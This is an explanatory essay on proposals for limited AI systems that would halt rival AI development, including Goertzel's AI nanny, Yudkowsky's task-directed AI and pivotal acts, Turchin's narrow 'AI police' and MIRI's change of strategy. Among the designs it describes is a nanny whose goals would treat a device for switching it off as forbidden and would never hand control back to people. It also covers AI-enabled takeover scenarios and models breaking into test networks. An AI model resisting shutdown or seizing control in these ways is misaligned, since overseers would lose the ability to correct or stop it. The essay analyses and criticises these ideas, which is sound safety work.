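# Limited AI systems as a means of stopping dangerous AI development

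## What problem are limited AI systems meant to solve?

Some writers on AI risk propose building a deliberately limited AI whose only job is to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Once it had done that, it would stop or hand control back to people. The proposals range from an "AI nanny" that watches the whole world for a fixed period to a system that carries out one order. They all address the same problem, which is that one developer's caution does not make the world safe if a careless developer can build a dangerous system a year later.

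A *narrow AI* is capable in one domain, such as chess or reading X-rays, but not in most others. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, and a *superintelligence* would be far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, most of which comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Alignment* is the work of making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. The people who worry most about superintelligence fear an unaligned one, which would pursue a goal nobody wanted with more skill than people could use to oppose it.

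### The race problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues bluntly that developers cannot prevent dangerous AI just by holding back. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. He says that weaker and weaker developers will become able to build a dangerous AI, because GPUs are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. His rough guess is that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If every powerful developer held back at once, that would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software also stopped everywhere. Building a weak, harmless system would not help either, since it would do no more than a sponge to stop a rival laboratory from catching up six months later.

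This argument rests on two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that followers catch up quickly. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, provide a partial measure of this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level the proprietary leaders had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete.

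These lags are much shorter than Yudkowsky's two years, though they do not measure quite the same thing. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer. A three-month lag also represents twice as much progress if the leaders double their pace. The firms behind the best open-weight models are themselves large and well funded, so we can infer little from their progress about how soon a small group could train such a model from scratch. But a small group may not need to, because it can download the weights, which developers cannot take back.

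The other claim, which no index can settle, is that at least one follower will build a dangerous system. If alignment turns out to be easy, more developers with AGI would pose no great threat, and a limited AI built to stop them would be unnecessary. The proposals make sense only if alignment is hard enough for some capable developers to get it wrong, and if a single failure can harm everyone.

Events in late 2026 have made the question more pressing. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. The first model to complete the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network had done so only in April. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,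 Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its largest piece of evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. This estimate offers limited support, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

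### Tools, oracles, task-directed AI and sovereigns

How dangerous an AI is depends partly on how much people let it decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified advanced AI on this basis in his book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises the scheme. To see how the types differ, suppose someone asks an AI to help with a dinner for eight on Saturday, and one guest is allergic to nuts.

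For someone hosting a dinner, a *tool AI* would be something like recipe software that rescales the quantities and flags the nuts. The host chooses the dishes, and the software has no aim of its own. An *oracle* only answers questions. The host asks what nut-free meal to cook for eight people, gets a menu, and does the shopping. A *task-directed AI*, which Bostrom calls a genie, carries out an order, such as getting the ingredients to the house by noon on Saturday for under £80. It might check whether a guest can eat coconut before it buys the food, and then it waits for the next instruction. A *sovereign* pursues long-term goals on its own judgment. If it were put in charge of the household's social life, it would decide whether to hold a dinner, whom to invite and what should happen next month, without anyone approving each step.

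A bounded amount of effort must also be enough to finish each order given to a task-directed AI. This condition is part of the definition in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. An order to have groceries on the doorstep by noon meets the condition, but "Make my dinners as good as possible" does not, because there is always something more to do.

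These labels don't measure how intelligent a system is. A pocket calculator is an oracle that beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Grace notes that an AI with an office job and long-range plans of its own would be a sovereign, even though it ruled over nothing. Bostrom holds that each type could more or less do the work of the others, and an oracle that writes excellent plans for people who always follow them is close to acting in the world itself. Yudkowsky has long objected to the idea that an oracle needs no goals. He argues that to answer a hard question, a system must decide what to find out and how to think about it, which already takes a powerful process aimed at a target. Calling a system an oracle or a genie therefore specifies who is supposed to make the decisions, but not how much harm the system could do if something went wrong inside it.

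### What counts as a pivotal act

An AI system that only orders groceries safely does not change the race between AI projects. Yudkowsky calls an action that would change it a *pivotal act*. Arbital's *Pivotal act* formally defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The long horizon is meant to pick out actions that affect whether humanity has a good long-term future at all. In practice, the term usually refers to a single action that ends or nearly ends the danger from rival AI projects.

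Yudkowsky calls this a guarded definition, meaning that he asks people not to stretch it. He expected them to be tempted to stretch it to cover work they already wanted to do. For example, someone applying for an AI safety grant might want to write about driverless lorries and unemployment because they know how to finish that paper. They could connect it to humanity's survival by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Even if each link holds, lost driving jobs are only one small influence among many on economic growth, so the paper would barely change the danger.

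Yudkowsky describes an oracle so tightly confined that it can only produce proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a system might be quite safe and could do a lot for mathematics, but nobody has found a way to use it to stop other developers from continuing to build dangerous AI.

By contrast, an AI could copy fifty human researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would let them do about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have far more time to work on it than everyone else, and Yudkowsky considers that enough to make the copying pivotal.

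Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs, voice assistants and trading systems. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red if the outcome is good and black if it is a catastrophe. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Customer demand for voice assistants rather than general AI doesn't remove the danger, because dealing any number of voice assistants leaves every ace in the deck. A card that turned the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although Yudkowsky calls that increase highly desirable. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would certainly change the game, for better or worse.

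Most limited AI proposals aim to stop dangerous AI development temporarily. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second step that turns the extra time into a lasting solution, or if it can last as long as that solution takes. A six-year delay is very useful to someone with a plan that needs six years, but without a plan, dangerous development resumes when the delay ends.

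Another commenter on Raemon's post objected to the concept of a pivotal act itself, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, and very little of its safety comes from one dramatic intervention. A defender of the term answered that AGI would be a new kind of event, so general lessons about complex systems cannot show whether it is an exception to them. That is true, but it does not show that AGI is an exception either. The card comparison also makes small improvements look more futile than they are, since enough cards worth one percentage point each would add up to a pivotal one. The guarded definition is most useful for testing proposals to end the danger with one system, but it is a poor guide to whether more modest work is worth doing.

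### Three kinds of limit

For Yudkowsky, the central question in work on limited AI is which pivotal act would make a system "a whole lot safer to build" if the system did "that thing and not some other things". Safety alone is easy to achieve. His examples of perfectly safe "AI" on Arbital are Google Maps and a rock with a sum painted on it. But most things worth doing seem to need general intelligence, and even a well-chosen goal can be very hard to describe so that the system pursues it safely.

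Answers to this question often fail to distinguish between limits on what a system can do, what it tries to do and how long it runs. Suppose someone hosting a dinner uses an AI assistant to shop for it. Without a payment card, the assistant cannot overspend. If it has the card and an instruction to stay under £80, it could overspend, and the host relies on it not trying to. If the card expires on Saturday night, the assistant cannot use it from Sunday onwards, whatever happened on Saturday.

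Limits on ability are the most reassuring, because they hold even if the system's aims are bad. A chess program cannot write a phishing email, but nobody had to remove that ability from it, and removing one from a general system is much harder. Yudkowsky explains in Arbital's *Limited AGI* that an AGI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers cannot set its ability high for one and low for the other. Limits are also hard to maintain because more skill and resources help with nearly any goal, so a capable system will tend to acquire them unless its designers prevent this everywhere it could arise.

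Limiting what the system tries to do does not reduce its abilities. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could paint every car in the world pink paints only one when someone asks for one pink car. Researchers call this *mild optimisation*, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In a related idea, *low impact*, the system avoids side effects outside its task. Both depend on designers shaping the system's aims correctly, which is itself an alignment problem, though perhaps a smaller one than teaching an AI everything that people value.

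Limits on how long a system runs are the easiest to state and probably the easiest to overrate. A chess program can run for decades without hurting anyone, while a powerful system could do harm within an hour, and switching it off would not undo what it did or stop any other program it started. Limiting a system's running time also differs from giving it a task that ends. A grocery order is complete when the food arrives, but a system told to guard the world for twenty years has an open-ended job for the whole period.

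## What designs have been proposed?

The best-known designs mostly do not combine limits on ability, aims and running time. Ben Goertzel's AI nanny would run for a fixed term but be more intelligent than any person. Alexey Turchin's later version would have narrow abilities but no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky's task-directed AI would do one job on request. The most recent of the four designs, from 2024, is a thought experiment about an AI that only frees its makers from competitive pressure.

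### Goertzel's AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) arrived at the nanny by ruling out other responses to the *Singularity*, an expected period in which machines smarter than people would transform the world faster than anyone could follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only the most dangerous lines of research. Goertzel doubted that slow, unsophisticated regulators could enforce that. Other writers wanted to give up far more, but he thought that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity. Yudkowsky hoped at the time to build a superintelligence that would stay friendly to people however much it rewrote itself, but Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to do that. He instead proposed a "mildly superhuman" system that would protect people from their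 own technology while they worked on that harder problem.

The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, and Goertzel compares the gap to the one between humans and apes. It would use powerful surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and buildings. It would have an explicit list of goals and choose the actions it calculated would serve them best.

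Some of the goals on Goertzel's list restrict the nanny. It has strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, raising its intelligence quickly, and doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It must also keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its instructions. Other goals require it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and to stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from meeting its other goals. It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

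Goertzel defines a forbidden technology as one that threatens the nanny's own work, so a device for switching the nanny off might well qualify. The nanny also hands over to another AI, not to people. They get up to two centuries to work out what that successor should be like, but nothing on the list returns control of the world to them.

This system is limited, since it has a fixed term and may not remake itself, but it is in no sense narrow. In Bostrom's scheme it would be a sovereign, because it pursues long-term goals on its own judgment. Goertzel's case for building it rests on five premises:

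1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. An AI nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
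5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel describes the last premise as a value judgment and the others as likely but uncertain claims of fact. If people can neither halt technology nor keep track of it, ordinary regulation will fail, and if small groups can do ever more damage, leaving things alone is reckless. The nanny would hold power only for a limited time because of the objection to permanent restraint. The argument depends most on the claim that a nanny is easier to build than a good superintelligence, which Goertzel calls commonsensical and does not argue for at length.

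Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI, according to Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. Goertzel had already answered a stronger objection, that the nanny would be even harder to build. He said that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself poses difficult philosophical and technical problems, which the nanny avoids because it does not radically rewrite itself. That is a fair reply about keeping goals stable, but it does nothing to ensure that the goals are right in the first place. Goertzel concedes that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the nanny might misread even the instruction to keep an open mind. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just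 after the nanny starts, when nobody could undo the mistake.

Goertzel accepted that installing the nanny would also take something like a world government. Either one party would impose it unilaterally, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. He favoured an open, international and democratic project, partly because its builders would find it harder to hide an override that obeyed only them. Once running, the nanny would have no operator and would decide for itself what a majority of people would oppose.

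*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) sets the nanny's end date at "within 200 years", a figure Goertzel calls arbitrary. The wording seems to allow an early handover, yet when he imagines researchers solving the problem after twenty years, he accepts that everyone would have to wait another 180. If the time ran out without a solution, one option would be to launch the nanny again. Goertzel also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with his own objection to permanent restraint.

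### Yudkowsky's task-directed AI

Yudkowsky's design, which he worked out in the years up to about 2017, leaves the long-term decisions to people. Arbital gives several reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A task-directed AI can check with its users before and during a task, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its designers can try to limit its power to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. They also have less to explain, since telling an AI what counts as curing cancer, without killing the patients or causing other harm, is difficult but probably simpler than telling it everything that matters to people. Yudkowsky thinks these advantages might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

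A task-directed AI also tempts its users to serve their own ends, because they control an obedient and very powerful system for as long as they keep giving it orders. A sovereign mostly avoids this problem, although its builders might be tempted to bend it to their own ends during development.

In the discussion below the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system will soon be too slow to compete if a person has to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He preferred an AI that predicts which instructions the person would give. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would need to understand people much better. For example, an AI could make a burrito with few side effects without being able to predict what anyone would think about the long-term impact of machine-made burritos on society. They did not settle the disagreement, which matters in a race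 because waiting for human approval takes time.

Developers still have to choose the task, and Arbital's *Minimality principle* offers a rule for doing so. It assumes that every small increase in the first AGI's power makes it a little more dangerous. The first AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the AGIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world. Here "least dangerous" refers more to the thinking the plan requires of the AI than to physical risk. For example, having an AI run a laboratory full of toxic chemicals could be less dangerous than having it persuade every government to sign a treaty. The laboratory might require only chemistry, while the treaty would require great skill at influencing people, which is a worrying ability in a system that nobody fully trusts.

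The same rule applies to the AI's internal workings. An AI may sometimes have to search every field of knowledge for a way to reach its goal, and Yudkowsky considers each such search dangerous. He would keep routine work within one field, make the AI get permission for each wider search, and have its operators check the results before it continued.

Arbital lists several acts that might be large enough to count as pivotal. One is to raise human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive now. A limited AI might instead upload people, copying their minds into software, and run the copies at speeds closer to an AI's own. It might prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Or it might develop nanotechnology that lets its operators do one of these things. Arbital's examples of achievements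 that would not count include curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is only a borderline case, although Goertzel wanted his nanny to provide something close to it.

Yudkowsky worked out the uploading act in most detail, and it shows what he hoped to gain by choosing the task carefully. The AI in his example is a *behaviourist genie*, which understands matter extremely well but is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. Its operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI must work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. It builds the device, the operators scan fifty researchers, and the AI's task is over.

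A copy running at 10,000 times normal speed would have 5,000 years to think during a six-month lead over rival projects. Hiring more people would not have the same effect, because much research has to be done in order. The researchers would also have time to check their work, which people in an ordinary race may not. Human minds would still do the hard moral and philosophical thinking, and the AI would need only engineering skill.

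The example assumes a lot, however. According to Arbital, it is an open problem how to tell an AI what makes a simulation faithful enough that the simulated person does not become psychotic. An AI that is not allowed to run test brains cannot easily find out either, so the first real test might be a copy of one of the fifty. The copies also do not slow outside projects, so they have to solve alignment and find a way to use the solution before a rival finishes a dangerous system.

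### MIRI's plan and its change of course

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, put a design of this kind at the centre of its strategy. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. It argued that people need a stable period to decide what such a future would be, because hurried decisions might lock in a terrible mistake. Before that, someone has to end what MIRI called the *acute risk period*, during which AGI could cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI expected that ending this period would take a new technology, and thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have task-directed AGI do a small set of science and engineering jobs.

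The AGI in this plan was to be "minimal", meaning it would have only the abilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI wanted developers to put alignment first and also keep the system's abilities low. It added a note saying that "minimal" did not mean "minimally aligned", because some readers had thought it was recommending as little safety work as possible.

MIRI also said that the project running such a system would need tight security, closed research, trustworthy leadership, enough money, a commitment to the common good and a very high priority on alignment. It would need a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would have to know what every part of the system was working on and how the parts fitted together. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. It described this series of steps as the most plausible route to success, and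 its own research addressed only the first step, finding kinds of AGI that people could understand and align.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI (2024) announced in a January strategy update that it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

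MIRI had long known how hard such an agreement would be to obtain and enforce, so it had placed more hope in a technical answer to the spread of AGI. It shifted toward an agreement after losing confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind early versions of ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than it had predicted, which contributed to the shift. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI describes the pause it hopes for as lasting "a very long time". By December of that year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research, and its researchers have since drafted a treaty for that purpose.

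MIRI, which had done the most to develop the task-directed design, therefore stopped expecting anyone to build it safely in time. This counts against the design, though perhaps less than it seems to, because MIRI concluded that aligning any AGI was out of reach for now and did not find a flaw in the idea of giving an AGI one bounded task. A commenter on MIRI's update argued that this conclusion was premature, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem. The old plan was to have an AGI create fast-thinking researchers, and part of that plan survived. According to the update, Soares and Yudkowsky both want people to improve human intelligence without that AGI, for example by uploading, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

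### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, disagreed with Goertzel about what to limit. His *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. A superintelligent guardian would then pose the same danger it was meant to prevent, so Turchin looked for the simplest system that could still police the world.

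Turchin described the problem as a contradiction in which AGI must both exist and not exist. Engineers do not build a nuclear reactor whose chain reaction they cannot predict, and by the same standard nobody should build AGI. But no world authority could stop every laboratory and individual from building it, and Turchin believes that only AI-powered control may be enough to prevent other disasters, such as biological ones. He took this way of stating problems from TRIZ, a method for inventors developed by the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller.

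Turchin avoids the contradiction by removing one property of AGI and keeping the rest. Without agency of its own, AI becomes an extension of human thinking, as with a brain implant. If it isn't artificial, it becomes something like an uploaded person. Without general intelligence, it becomes a narrow AI that gets its strength from huge amounts of data and other resources. Turchin develops this last version, which works only if a system without general intelligence can police dangerous AI development. Yudkowsky denies that any weak system could.

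In the first of the plan's two main stages, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. Turchin considers such an agency the most likely candidate because it has money, computers, secret data and skilled staff, and because it can learn from published research without publishing its own. He expects the lead to last perhaps no more than a year.

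The agency must also know that it is ahead, but rivals may hide or exaggerate their abilities. Turchin gives the example of the Allied code-breaking machine in the Second World War. He argues that the Allies could infer that Germany had nothing similar, because otherwise Germany would have adopted harder codes. He concludes that a state would first need an overwhelming advantage in information.

In the second stage, the state uses its lead to set up what Turchin calls "AI police". This system would identify every research centre capable of banned AI work and monitor each one for early signs of danger. Turchin compares it to a predictive policing scheme in New Orleans, which used software from the company Palantir to pick out potential criminals from their activity on social networks and then watch them more closely. The AI police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without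 blind spots. He worries that in a centralised system nobody would watch the people in charge. Once the police were in place, the state would ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along some safe path, and Turchin sets no date for the system to close.

Turchin says he does not recommend this plan. He presents it as what a hypothetical "rational" agent would do, and warns that it could be dangerous and immoral because it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without being sure of winning. He would much rather see countries form a committee on global risks through the United Nations, although he thinks even this committee would need AI police. The first stage of the plan may also not prepare a state for the second. A state that got ahead by gathering information could use the same tools for policing, but one that got ahead with a system for winning strategic games would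 have to quickly develop its AI police from scratch.

The plan also relies on an outdated claim. Turchin wrote that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, which would give a state time to use narrow AI before it had to face AGI. By late 2026 the strongest systems were general models, including the two that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. A state that wanted such a lead today would probably use a general model, and would then lose the safety that narrowness was supposed to provide.

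Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, place both nannies in a wider scheme. A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sort the global solutions into four groups:

- No AI: a ban, or some other obstacle, keeps anyone from building AGI.
- One AI: the first powerful system prevents the others. Both nannies belong here.
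- Many AIs: a network of systems keeps any single one from taking over.
- Humans inside AI: people become part of the AI or use it to extend their own minds.

They judged a worldwide ban unworkable at the time because only a powerful global government could enforce it. Four years later, MIRI began seeking an international halt, although no such government existed.

Turchin and Denkenberger's earlier version of this scheme also ranks possible nannies by intelligence. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban. The next is a large international AI project that relies on stored knowledge, followed by the network of narrow AI police and then Goertzel's superhuman guardian. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a system at some intermediate level would be strong enough to control AI research and weak enough for people to control, but they give no evidence that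 such a level exists.

### An AI that only buys time

Goertzel and Turchin say little about how people would decide that the emergency was over. Cederborg (2024) focuses on that decision in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*. Cederborg describes a limited AI as one designed to reduce external time pressure, so that its makers can design another AI without hurrying.

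Cederborg imagines a group of people who have raised their own intelligence and then launch such a system. It uploads them, gives them unlimited time to work, and permanently removes the threat from every competing project without having to interfere with any of them. It also keeps everyone calm and sane. The AI lets the group launch a sovereign if a majority votes for it, and a majority can also take away a member's vote. In another version, the public controls the AI, and a two-thirds majority in a referendum can approve the launch.

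Nobody could build this from the description, and Cederborg does not suggest that anyone could. He makes generous assumptions to show that a group safe from all its rivals might still rush because of internal pressures. The scenario does specify who may end the period of protection and by what vote. It adds a constitution to Yudkowsky's uploading example and assumes there is no danger from outside.

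### What a complete design has to do

The designs differ as much in who controls them and when they end as in what they can do.

| Design | What it can do | What it is told to do | Who runs it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI nanny (2011) | Outthink people, watch the whole world, control robots | Hold back dangerous technology; end disease and scarcity | Itself, once governments or a single power install it | Within 200 years, when it cedes control to a smarter AI |
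| Task-directed AI (to about 2017) | Whatever its task needs, and ideally no more | Carry out one bounded order, such as uploading researchers | A trustworthy, closed project with a lead over its rivals | When it has carried out the order |
| Narrow AI nanny (2018) | Gather and analyse data on a vast scale | Give a state a decisive lead, then find banned AI research | The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower | No date given |
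| Time-buying AI (2024) | Upload its makers and remove all outside threats | Protect the makers while they work | The makers, by majority vote | When they vote to launch a sovereign |

To stop dangerous AI development everywhere, any of these systems would have to detect relevant projects, decide which are dangerous, interrupt those, and keep monitoring afterwards. No proposed design fully describes all four functions.

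Dangerous AI development is easiest to detect when it needs rare equipment. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories in the world in 2019, and put the number of large data centres, supercomputers and similar sites in the thousands. An authority could plausibly watch that many places. Someone who modifies a downloaded model on modest hardware is much harder to find.

Deciding which projects to stop is hard because dangerous projects would be rare and would look much like the others. Suppose developers start 10,000 sizeable AI projects a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a system judges each project correctly 99% of the time. It would flag about 100 harmless projects along with the ten dangerous ones, so roughly ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. It would also miss one dangerous project every ten years on average. That may be too many if a single failure can harm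 everyone, but a stricter system would halt even more harmless work.

The proposals are vaguest about interruption. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have robots and a mandate to prevent threatening technologies, but he does not say how far it may go to carry out that mandate. Turchin relies on the power of a dominant state, and Cederborg assumes that the problem no longer exists. Interruption could mean anything from refusing a licence to using force, and most political objections to these designs concern where in that range a system would act.

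Closing a laboratory stops dangerous AI development only temporarily, because the people who worked there still know how to build the AI. A system meant to prevent it must therefore keep watch for a long time. Goertzel and Turchin accept this and propose permanent or near-permanent surveillance. Yudkowsky's uploading task avoids long-term surveillance, but only because it performs none of the four functions. It gives one group of researchers a great deal of time to think, and they would then have to solve alignment and deal with everyone else.

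The work could also be divided, with software searching for suspicious projects and people judging the cases and ordering any interruption. Such software would need much less general ability than Goertzel's nanny. But the response would be only as fast as the people making the decisions, so a dangerous project might finish before they acted.

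## Can a system be narrow enough to trust and still strong enough to stop others?

Software that only searches for suspicious AI projects, and leaves every decision to people, would be fairly easy to trust, but it could not stop anyone by itself. An AI that could stop everyone would be much harder to trust. Yudkowsky believes that every limited AI fails in one of these two ways. His reasoning amounts to an argument with four premises:

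1. A limited AI ends the danger only if it stops every other project that would build a dangerous AI.
2. Stopping all of those projects takes great power, since many of them are rich, skilled and unwilling to stop.
3. An AI with that much power must have general ability.
4. An AI with that much general ability is safe only if its designers have solved the alignment problem, at least for the task they give it.

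If all four premises are true, nobody can use a limited AI to put off solving the alignment problem, because they would have to solve it before they could safely turn the AI on. Defenders of limited AI mostly accept that one missed project could cause a disaster, so they dispute the other three premises.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak system will do

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made an early version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They considered building either an oracle or an AI held in check by outside constraints. They thought that even if one of these worked, it might only delay the danger, because other teams might be close behind and some would be less careful. They also objected that making an AI nanny safe would take nearly all the work of making a self-improving AI safe, and the same objection applies to an AI clever enough to hold those teams back.

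A weak pivotal act is something an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous that would still keep every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that nobody has found such an act because there isn't one. If people could already stop all dangerous projects, they would not need to wait for an AI. They can't, because the people running those projects are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. The AI would therefore have to do something its users could not have worked out themselves, and a system that can do that is not safe just because it is weak.

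He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out its one major task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods cannot meet even this low standard, partly because developers cannot practise the real task. They can train a system on safe problems as often as they like, but its good behaviour has to carry over to a far more dangerous task that they can attempt only once.

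The weakest step in this reasoning is the inference that if people cannot do this now, the AI must think of something people could not. People fail at many jobs only because they have too little time. Suppose an authority watches 5,000 data centres, and each produces 2,000 pages of activity records a day, or ten million pages in total. If a trained inspector can read 200 pages a day, the authority needs 50,000 inspectors, which it probably cannot hire. Software that read as well as an average inspector would solve the problem without producing any ideas beyond its users' abilities.

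### How much power the job takes

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky discussed in writing what a first AGI would have to do. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years. He thought that one of them would have to use that time to do something that would keep the world safe once many more developers had it.

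His usual example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines and uses them to melt every GPU in the world. He does not recommend this. The machines would have to find the chips in a complicated world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of the power required. When someone proposes a safety method, he asks how it would align a system that could melt all the GPUs. Usually, he says, either the system could not melt the GPUs or the method would not make such a powerful system easy to align.

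Yudkowsky's *strawberry task* measures the same power with a harmless goal. An AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, put them on a plate, and then do nothing else. Nobody can do this today, because matching millions of cells would take far more control over living matter than any laboratory has. The task hurts no one and no one opposes it, so the only difficulties are whether the AI can do it and whether it does only that. But an AI that could build a strawberry cell by cell could presumably build a disease the same way.

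In both examples, a group acting alone stops AI projects through engineering, which is only one way to stop them. Most large AI developers are companies with known addresses, and they buy their chips from a small number of suppliers. A government can close a laboratory with a court order and a few police officers. The strawberry task is a fair measure of the power a group would need without government help, but it overstates what the group would need if the most important governments helped.

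### Data and political support as substitutes for intelligence

Turchin argues that data and the resources of a state can take the place of general intelligence. His example is the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher. It could only generate and test guesses about the cipher's settings, yet Turchin credits it with giving the Allies informational control over their enemies.

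He describes several ways narrow AI might let a nuclear power defeat its rivals. It might locate all of an enemy's missiles and find out how to disable them, or plant software in the systems that control them. Better factories might produce more and cheaper drones and missiles. A program might also learn to win a nuclear conflict, as other programs have learned to win at Go. The state might never have to fight, because a convincing lead could be enough to make its rivals accept inspections. But it might first have to demonstrate that it could disarm them.

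Turchin's own qualifications weaken this reply. He says a program that plays world politics like a board game is unlikely without AGI, because it would need a nearly perfect model of the world. He also uses researcher Kaj Sotala's distinction between a major strategic advantage and a decisive one, and counts most of his examples as major. He warns that a smaller advantage makes a takeover riskier and probably more violent. Breaking Enigma, for example, helped the Allies a great deal, but they still had to fight for years. Turchin shows that a narrow system can add to the power of a state that is already very strong, but not that it can give decisive power to anyone else.

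*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, criticises plans to shut down rival projects by force. A commenter there described a trade-off between technical and political ability. In the commenter's two extreme cases, someone who could build an aligned, planet-sized superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technology. The commenter found neither case plausible and expected any realistic plan to need some of each, with more of one making up for less of the other.

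The same commenter argued that a dangerous AI should be only as powerful as its job requires, just as a phone app should have only the permissions it needs. On this view, alignment is a matter of degree. Almost any safety method will fail if the AI is powerful enough, but a better method makes a somewhat more powerful AI safe to run. Developers then need methods good enough for the weakest AI that can do the job, not a solution to the whole alignment problem. With political support, a weaker AI can do that job.

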